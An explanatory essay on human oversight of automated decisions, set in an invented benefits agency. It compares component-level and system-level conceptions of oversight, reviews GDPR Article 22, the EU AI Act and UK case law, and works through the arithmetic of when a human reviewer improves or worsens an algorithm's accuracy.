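# Human oversight of automated decisions: checking the output or designing the whole system

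## Two ways to think about human oversight

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people monitor what an automated system produces and step in when it errs. Public agencies and companies rely on it wherever software makes or recommends important decisions, such as those about bail, job interviews, diagnoses or welfare payments. Laws in the European Union, Canada and elsewhere require it in some form. As Green describes it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the hope is to keep the accuracy and consistency expected of an algorithm while a person guards against its errors and considers each individual's circumstances.

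Writers agree less about where that protection comes from. In the component-level view, it comes from a person whom the organisation places at one point in the decision process, usually after the machine's output. In the system-level view, oversight is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines, information, workload and authority. Few writers hold either view in its pure form, but the two lead to different questions about the same office.

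The example here is an invented benefits agency that handles 1,000 claims a week, though Green notes that real welfare agencies do use algorithms to determine eligibility. An algorithm recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker must approve, change or reject the recommendation before anything goes out to the claimant. That step is a checkpoint, the caseworker is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

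Someone who holds the component-level conception asks whether a competent person signs off each claim, knows the benefit rules, can open the file, and may reverse a refusal without her manager's permission. If so, they would say the office has human oversight of all 1,000 claims it handles each week. Official definitions are often similar. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of "at least one human operator" in monitoring. Green, a critic of policies that rely on such checks, uses the term just as narrowly, to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

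Someone who holds the system-level conception evaluates the whole office. They ask how many of the 1,000 claims it decides correctly, and who would notice, and how soon, if the algorithm began to misread one kind of payslip and valid claims started to fail. They ask how many caseworkers share the load, since one person on a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each claim and five people have 12. They also ask whether anyone reads the overrides and corrects the algorithm, and whether a claimant whom the office wrongly refused can get the decision reopened. The caseworker's competence is still one of several things that affect the answers.

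The payslip fault might also be hard to spot one claim at a time. A caseworker might find each bad refusal slightly odd but none plainly wrong, while the pattern would be obvious in the weekly totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, covers both individual decisions and wider patterns by dividing oversight into layers. In the invented office, a caseworker who corrects one claim would belong to the real-time layer. An analyst who tracks refusal rates and has the algorithm retrained would belong to the systemic layer, and an official who uses claimants' complaints to force a change would belong to the compliance layer. One person may fill several of these roles.

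Part of the disagreement is about what the word "oversight" covers. A defender of the component-level conception can accept that workload and training matter. The report of the Dagstuhl seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a working group's view that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, though oversight cannot be effective without them. On the system-level conception, they are part of oversight. An agency that has to show it has oversight would need to identify the caseworker on either conception, but on the system-level one it would also have to produce its staffing plan and error rates.

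### A cognitive strand and an institutional strand

Two groups of writers take the system-level view from different starting points. They are easy to confuse because both say that a signature is not enough and both write about sociotechnical systems.

The cognitive strand comes from psychology and engineering. *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article by Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, is an early and clear statement of it. Woods imagined a computer consultant of the kind designers were then inclined to build, which controls the gathering of data and offers a solution that the user accepts or overrides. Woods argued that this design gives the person two jobs, to supply the machine with data and to filter out its bad answers. The designers call the machine "the system" and count it effective if its solutions are usually correct. Woods proposed to call the person and the machine together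 the system, and to count it effective if they perform as well as possible jointly, and better than either could alone. *Cognitive systems engineering*, a 1983 paper by Hollnagel and Woods reprinted in 1999, supplies the underlying idea. A cognitive system uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions, and a person and a machine can together form a joint cognitive system.

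Woods advised designers to find what limits people's performance with their present tools before building anything. In the benefits office, a second, independent judgment may help if caseworkers are inconsistent or forget rules. If they overlook a document in a thick file, they need help finding the relevant page, which a recommendation to refuse doesn't provide. It also matters when the recommendation appears on the screen, what appears beside it, and whether the caseworker can tell which claims the algorithm handles well.

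The institutional strand comes from law and public administration and covers choices made before any claim arrives, including who decided that the agency should use the algorithm and with what justification, who audits it, and who pays for enough caseworkers. Green's proposal for institutional oversight, for example, requires an agency to justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it. Much regulatory guidance also belongs to this strand. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) ties the effectiveness of oversight to its design and implementation, and calls for documentation, training and organisational practices in proportion to the risk. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related complaint that research on human checks centres on the person operating the system. It argues that whether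 a caseworker judges soundly with AI support is only part of what is at stake in consequential decisions.

An office can meet the standard of one strand and fail that of the other. Suppose that the caseworkers and the algorithm together decide claims more accurately than either would alone, but the algorithm draws on data that the public never agreed the agency could use. The office does well on joint performance, but Green would still want the agency to stop, since he holds that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight. Now suppose that a public body has approved the algorithm, auditors visit every year and the staffing is generous, but the screen shows only "refuse", with no way to see what led to it. The institution has done much of what Green wants, but the caseworker is badly placed to judge whether the refusal is right.

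The two strands also differ in what they take as given. Measuring joint performance requires a standard for a good decision. In a benefits office that standard is disputed because, as Green points out, officials are supposed to treat everyone alike under the rules and also respond to individual circumstances, and these aims conflict. Researchers in the cognitive strand usually need someone to have settled the balance between them before they can measure performance. How to settle it, and who has the right to, are institutional questions.

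### In the loop and on the loop

A person's role in an automated process is usually described by their position relative to a loop. A person in the loop must take part before any decision is issued. A person on the loop monitors the process and may step in. Some writers add a person in command, who determines how the system works at a high level. If nobody is in or on the loop, the human is said to be out of the loop. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats the in, on and in-command models as useful but partial, on the grounds that each marks a specific point of human involvement while oversight extends further.

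Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal one. They ask whether a decision would still be made if the person were absent. If every caseworker in the invented office fell ill, the recommendations would pile up and no claimant would get an answer. The caseworkers are therefore constitutive of the process, and Baum and Laux compare a person in this role to a gate. If the agency instead let each recommendation take effect after 48 hours unless a caseworker stopped it, decisions would go out even with everyone ill. The caseworkers would then be corrective, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch, though their screens might look exactly the same as before. A widely used scale of levels of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, with veto slightly more automated, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between the person's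 causal roles.

Under the veto rule, a caseworker who stops and changes 15 of the 1,000 decisions is a necessary cause of those 15 and of none of the others. When she looks at a decision and deliberately lets it pass, she makes no causal difference to it, but Baum and Laux do not regard her as idle, since she would have stopped a defective one.

Corrective involvement can be synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory, depending on when it happens. It is synchronous when a caseworker can stop a decision before it takes effect. It is asynchronous when an auditor samples last week's decisions after they have taken effect, because her findings can change only later ones. If the agency instead holds the week's decisions until she has finished, her review is synchronous, however long it takes. Involvement is anticipatory when someone sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the algorithm may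 never recommend refusal merely because a document is missing, and revises them in response to what happens. Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revise as design.

Their most important claim for the benefits office is that a person can be a necessary link in every decision and still provide no oversight. They define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor operations consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Being in the loop requires only that no decision can be issued without the person's contribution, whatever she is thinking when she makes it. A caseworker who rubber-stamps claims, clicking "approve" 1,000 times without examining any claim in a way that could change the result, is therefore in the loop but is not an overseer.

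Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight always belongs on the loop, because overseeing a process means supervising it from outside. The same caseworker may both run the process and oversee it, but then she is checking something she is part of, which they treat as a problem for designers. Designers can put an independent person at the systemic or compliance layer, or build the software to show where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Other researchers have begun to adopt the scheme, including in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study.

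How much of this is discovery and how much definition? The rule that an overseer must stand outside the decision chain is a proposal about how to use a word, and Baum and Laux present it as one. Others draw the line elsewhere. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, start from computability theory. They model the automated procedure as a machine that can pause and put questions to a human, whose answers it then uses. What interests them is whether her answers can alter the output:

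- In trivial monitoring, the output is fixed whatever she says, and all she can do is stop the machine before it finishes.
- In an endpoint action, the machine puts one real question to her at the end and her answer is the output.
- In an involved interaction, there is more than one real question, and possibly no limit on how many.

A route planner, for example, may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with her from the start.

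Chiodo and colleagues place trivial monitoring on the loop, while Baum and Laux place any mandatory sign-off in the loop, even if the person can only approve or stop a decision. They therefore classify a caseworker with only those two options differently. Baum and Laux emphasise that no decision is issued without her, and Chiodo and colleagues emphasise that she cannot change it. Both facts affect a claimant's chances, but neither determines whether the caseworker can recognise a bad refusal. The caseworker in the invented office can turn a refusal into a grant, so she is in the loop on both accounts.

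### Oversight and control

Human oversight can mean reviewing individual decisions or designing the system that produces them. A caseworker reviews a decision when she considers one person's claim. The agency designs the system when it chooses the algorithm, sets the threshold for refusal, limits what the algorithm may refuse and decides how many caseworkers to hire. The caseworker cannot change the threshold by reviewing claims more carefully.

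The words "oversight" and "control" have no settled meaning. Calling the first activity oversight and the second control through design and policy fits Green's usage and, roughly, that of Langer and colleagues, for whom oversight means monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the words in almost the opposite way. Drawing on management research, they define control as operational work done before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. They define oversight as either taking place after the event or being a matter of policy and governance. Under these definitions, the caseworker's approval is control and the annual audit is oversight. The table shows how the main schemes would classify some possible arrangements in the benefits office.

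| Arrangement | Green | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must approve each recommendation | Human oversight | In the loop | Control |
| An auditor samples past decisions and has the algorithm adjusted | Outside "human oversight" | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight |
| The agency limits in advance what the algorithm may refuse | Outside "human oversight" | On the loop, anticipatory, if the agency can revise the limits | Control |
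| A public body approves the algorithm before use | Institutional oversight | Outside the scheme, which covers running systems | Oversight |

Manheim and Homewood also show that it matters where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, an automated production line has a human quality inspector. A manager can describe this as two parts, a line and a check on the line, or as a single sociotechnical system with a person in its loop. The machinery and the inspector are the same in both descriptions. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, but add that it can affect how people run the system in practice. The manager of the benefits office has the same choice. If the manager treats the algorithm as the system, a wrong refusal that a caseworker approves is a machine error plus a failed check, and the manager will probably look first at the caseworker. If the manager treats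 the office as the system, the wrong refusal is the office's error, and the manager has to find out which part of the arrangement let it through.

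## How the law places a person after the algorithm

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms to find out what governments ask of the person who checks an algorithm, and sorted them by the most prominent principle in each. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk-assessment tools that American courts and one child-welfare department use. Green found the documents through news stories, academic articles and searches for recent legislation, so his counts may not be representative of laws worldwide. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when he read it.

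Twenty of the documents, all of them legislation, restrict decisions that come "solely" from automated processing. Their model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many other countries have copied with changes. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa forbid such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the laws include one of the most common protections, a right to have a person review the decision afterwards and consider changing it.

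Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases with a high or very high impact. All ten documents about American risk tools are in this group, so most of it comes from a few local controversies. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Its human services department defends the tool against critics by pointing out that supervisors have "full discretion" over how to screen calls. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts a defendant's chances of a new arrest, partly because they could decide how much weight to give the score.

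The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input, though none defines the term precisely. Green drew three components from them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which takes competence and authority. She must understand how it works and reaches its output. She must also avoid depending on it and consider all the information relevant to the case. Green doubts that these conditions improve outcomes much, partly because officials who can override an algorithm often do so badly. Meeting the conditions also depends on more than the reviewer. In the invented benefits office, a job description can give a caseworker authority, but she can consider all the relevant information only if the screen shows it and she has time to read it.

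### Article 22 of the GDPR

Many of these laws follow Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, lists three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or economic situation. If the benefits agency let its algorithm send out refusals unchecked, the refusals would meet all three conditions.

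Such decisions can still be lawful if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An online lender might argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, whereas the benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises it. The agency would face stricter conditions if it used health data to decide disability claims. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in either case.

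An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, lists a right to human intervention among the safeguards for all such decisions, whatever their legal basis.

A person can therefore enter the process before or after the agency decides. If a caseworker takes part before the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. If not, a claimant may be able to ask for human intervention afterwards. Green objects that this later right puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom will lack the means or knowledge to use it. The Dutch data protection authority has since published survey research that supports his point about knowledge. According to PPC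 Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention.

The wording also gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. If the benefits agency automated all 1,000 of its weekly decisions, it would need an authorising law with safeguards, and it would have to tell claimants about the automation and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. On a literal reading, it could avoid these requirements by paying one caseworker to click "approve" on every decision, because the decisions would no longer be solely automated, even though the outcomes would be the same.

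It is unclear how many systems escape in this way. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the vast majority of AI deployments probably fall outside the "solely automated" category, but gives no count. The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human in the loop without disclosing what that person does. It identifies a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. Green claims more firmly that restricting solely automated decisions has no effect on many of the most controversial public-sector uses, because a person typically already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare.

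### How regulators and courts narrowed the gap

Regulators tried to close this loophole by interpreting the word "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, asked in its 2018 guidance for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green). Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must weigh the algorithm's recommendation alongside all the other available information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office added that a decision remains within Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

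The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It dealt with a different way around Article 22, in which one company produces the score and another makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the inputs and their weights a trade secret. It also maintained that it only sent information to its partners and that they made the decisions.

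The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed that under SCHUFA's argument nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA had not taken the decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. It asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

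The CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the observation that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The law firm Bristows' post *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this protects people without their having to invoke it.

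This moves the law some way towards the system-level conception. The presence of a bank employee between the score and the refusal is no longer decisive, and a court has to ask how far refusals depend on the score. One loan file can't show what happens "in almost all cases", so the court needs evidence about the lender's practice as a whole. Even then, employees may often agree with the scores only because the scores are good.

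The judgment's reasoning about the missing explanation fits a chain of separate organisations, but it's less clear how it applies to an agency that runs its own algorithm and could explain it. An agency that buys scores from a vendor is in much the same position as the bank. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU sent several questions back to the Wiesbaden court, including whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal and whether credit scoring fell under a lawful exception. Later enforcement has continued in the same direction as the judgment. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual score calculations.

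Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a company that did claim to have its own human reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers argued that no human had been meaningfully involved, while Uber relied on its human reviews. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court found on the facts that these reviews were only a symbolic act. The judges also refused to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

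The court ruled on related claims against Uber and against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. In these cases it treated several processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for probable fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) reported that the district court had earlier ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

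In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for having no human reviewer at all. Uber had blocked drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud or who had poor customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that software was making decisions about them.

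Uber is appealing and disputes some of the facts. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The case concerns conduct between 2018 and 2022. Even if the fine stands, it will do little to clarify how much a reviewer has to do, because the authority found that there was no reviewer.

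The Dutch authority had taken up that question in a consultation in March 2025. Its draft, as PPC Land summarises it, expects reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, would also expect an employer's reviewers to see why the system flagged a particular person, to depart from its proposals often enough to show that they really can, and to have the time, training and standing to disagree in front of a reluctant manager. These are one consultant's tests and no court has to follow them, but they show that judging whether review is "meaningful" soon involves looking at the reviewer's workload and manager.

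Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with a set of conditions under which automation is allowed, and would let organisations automate a decision even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. EDRi's later post *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the proposal. In June 2026, as the package moved to the European Parliament, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a policy blog post that favoured other parts of the reform, predicted that the member states would deliver less than the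 Commission had wanted.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with the conditions in which people oversee a system. Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service. Article 26 concerns the deployer, who uses it. The invented benefits agency would be a deployer, and also a provider if it had built the algorithm itself. The table lists the main duties and the conception of oversight each one fits.

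| Duty | Article | Who acts | Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively during use | 14 | Provider | System-level |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | 14 | Provider | Both |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | 14 | Provider | Component-level |
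| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | 14 | Provider | Component-level |
| Act on a remote biometric identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it | 14 | Deployer | Component-level |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 | Deployer | Mostly component-level |
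| Monitor the system in operation, keep its logs and report serious incidents | 26 | Deployer | System-level |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of looking for information oneself. A system-level response might change when the recommendation appears or how many claims each caseworker handles. Article 14 is narrower. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, but not to show that they resist it. The power to disregard an output also belongs to the individual overseer. This power is more useful than the mere presence of a person, which would satisfy a literal reading of Article 22, but the overseer still has to recognise a wrong output before she can disregard it.

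The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, adds a second human reviewer. If each reviewer independently missed one false match in five, both would miss one in 25. If the same convincing matches fooled both reviewers, the rate could stay near one in five. Separate confirmation helps most when the reviewers' errors are independent, which adding a reviewer does not guarantee. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

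Article 26 comes closest to the system-level conception when it requires "support" for overseers. A benefits agency could read this as a duty to give caseworkers enough time, access to the full file and a manager who accepts overrides, or as a duty to provide a telephone number for technical help. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or requires the deployer to measure whether its overseers catch errors. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to do the job. The Act does leave much open, but Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing the overseer.

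The GDPR and the AI Act may also call for a person at different positions in the decision process. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, but in their view oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act belongs on the loop. Under the 48-hour veto rule in the invented benefits office, well-prepared caseworkers with good tools and the power to intervene might provide effective oversight in the sense of Article 14. But most claims would go through without anyone having decided them, so the agency would probably still need an exception under Article 22. If it instead required a signature on each claim, it could satisfy a literal reading of Article 22 even if its caseworkers provided no effective oversight. An agency subject to both laws therefore has to examine each article's requirements separately.

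Companies and agencies have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The part of the Omnibus package that amends the AI Act, which is separate from the proposal on Article 22, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about benefits, jobs or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR remains the main source of EU case law on human checks.

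### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 and written a test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. Under the new Article 22A, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This resembles the CJEU's question about how strongly a lender draws on a score, but the UK test applies directly to a single organisation that both calculates the score and makes the decision.

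The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Articles 22B and 22C keep a restriction on solely automated decisions that involve sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it has a lawful basis and provides safeguards, which include telling people about the decision, letting them make representations and contest it, and giving them access to human intervention. A UK benefits agency that dealt only with payslips would therefore gain less from a nominal reviewer than under the old Article 22, because full automation would no longer need a special exception. A nominal reviewer would also be less likely to keep a decision from counting as solely automated, since that now depends on the quality of her involvement.

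Much depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which Article 22A leaves to judgment in each case. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations describing cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful. A minister could in principle use this power to decide whether a caseworker who has 2.4 minutes for each claim is meaningfully involved.

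## When a human check improves the result, and when it does not

A reviewer can correct an algorithm's wrong recommendations, but she can also reverse right ones. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the algorithm is wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. Review raises accuracy only if

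*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the benefits agency's algorithm is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 weekly claims. The caseworkers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly reverse 4% of its correct recommendations. They fix 20 claims and introduce errors in 38 of the other 950, so the office ends the week with 68 errors instead of 50. To break even, they could wrongly reverse no more than 20 of the 950, an *f* of about 2.1%.

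A more accurate algorithm is harder to improve by review. If it were wrong on only 10 claims, the same caseworkers would correct four, and break-even *f* would fall to about 0.4%. Upgrading the software can therefore make a useful check harmful. Caseworkers with an *f* of 1% would remove a net total of about ten errors a week with the old algorithm, but add about six with the new one. If they reversed recommendations at random, *h* would equal *f*, and review would help only if the algorithm was wrong more than half the time.

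Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the opportunity and the risk of replacing a machine's answer with a person's. They measured both on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when people supervise AI systems. Groups of three people corrected the AI model Sonnet on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity) and gave a wrong answer where Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). Using the people's answers every time would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

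### Shared mistakes

A reviewer is unlikely to correct an error that she would have made herself. Suppose that a machine and a person separately decide the same 100 yes-or-no claims, with these results:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 |

The machine alone scores 90 and the person alone scores 80. The best possible team would choose the right answer whenever either of them had it, and would score 96. Both are wrong on the other four claims. Since each claim has only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, so no disagreement prompts a second look.

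The person and the machine disagree on 22 claims. Both are right on 74 others, so the team must choose the right answer in more than 16 of the 22 disagreements to beat the machine's 90. Always deferring to the machine gets exactly 16 right. The person therefore improves the result only if she has some sense of which six disagreements she got right.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, write the accuracy of such a team as the same kind of sum, and estimated its terms from ten sets of past decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. When people had the wrong answer and the AI advised the right one, they adopted it 34% of the time. When they had the right answer and the AI advised the wrong one, they kept their own 80% of the time. At those rates the team in the example would score about 84, better than the person and worse than the machine.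 Keeping one's own answer helps in the six claims where only the person is right, but it loses more correct answers than that in the 16 where only the machine is right.

How well a person and a machine can do together depends on how much their errors overlap. If all ten of the machine's errors were among the person's 20, the best possible team would score 90, no better than the machine alone. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only two claims, and the best possible team would score 98. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported that AI assistance brought smaller gains in judging book reviews, a task where the AI's errors coincided more with people's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit for teams that choose between answers by confidence. If both parties are right 80% of the time, they can gain only when the correlation between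 their errors is below 0.8, and the limit tightens as they become more accurate.

Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a person who is somewhat less accurate than a second model may still be the more useful check.

### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. Many people would say that leaving someone without money for rent is worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. To account for this, the agency has to calculate the effect of review separately for refusals and grants, because reviewing refusals removes wrongful refusals but adds wrongful grants, and reviewing grants does the reverse.

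Suppose that the algorithm recommends 300 refusals and 700 grants and is wrong on 25 of each. With *h* at 40% and *f* at 4% as before, the 20 corrections and 38 spoiled claims divide up like this:

| Caseworkers review | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| 300 recommended refusals | 10 wrongful refusals | 11 wrongful grants |
| 700 recommended grants | 10 wrongful grants | 27 wrongful refusals |

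Let *R* be the cost of a wrongful refusal and *G* the cost of a wrongful grant. Reviewing refusals is worthwhile if *e·h·R* > (1 − *e*)*·f·G*, where *e* is now the error rate among refusals. In the example this means 10*R* > 11*G*, so a wrongful refusal only has to cost slightly more than a wrongful grant. For reviewing grants, *R* and *G* swap places and the condition becomes 10*G* > 27*R*.

If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, reviewing refusals reduces the total harm by the equivalent of 39 wrongful grants a week, while reviewing grants increases it by the equivalent of 125. Reviewing everything would raise the number of wrongful refusals from 25 to 42. An agency that wanted above all to protect claimants would do better to have its caseworkers check only the refusals.

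The harm done by a mistaken override also depends on what the override does. Chiodo and colleagues point out that common designs, in which a person either accepts the machine's output or corrects it, effectively require that person to be as good at the task as the machine. A person who can abort the task only has to recognise that something is wrong. If a caseworker sent a doubtful refusal to a colleague instead of turning it into a grant, a mistaken suspicion would only delay the decision by a few days, and the agency could tolerate a much higher *f*.

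These sums also assume that nobody's behaviour changes because a check exists. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, tested that assumption in tennis, where the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system reviews officials' line calls. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points under review, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials shifted towards avoiding the kind of error that Hawk-Eye had previously overturned. In tennis the machine checks the people, but a benefits agency might respond similarly. If managers let the algorithm refuse more readily because a caseworker will look at the refusals, *e* rises.

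### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Both *h* and *f* depend on how well the caseworker can recognise errors and how readily she overrides. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for judgments on uncertain evidence, separates these two factors. In this framework, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to her. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong recommendations and that of correct ones. Her threshold is how suspicious a recommendation has to look before she overrides it.

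*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing human oversight in these terms. It includes the detection of unfair outputs, which requires somebody to choose a standard of fairness first.

Sensitivity, *d′*, can be calculated from the two rates as *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. An *h* of 40% and an *f* of 4% give a *d′* of about 1.5. The table shows how a caseworker with that sensitivity would handle the 1,000 claims at different thresholds, assuming the standard model with two equally wide bell curves.

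| She overrides when the chance of an error reaches | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7% | 35 | 151 | 166 |
| about 19% | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| about 50% | 5 | 3 | 48 |

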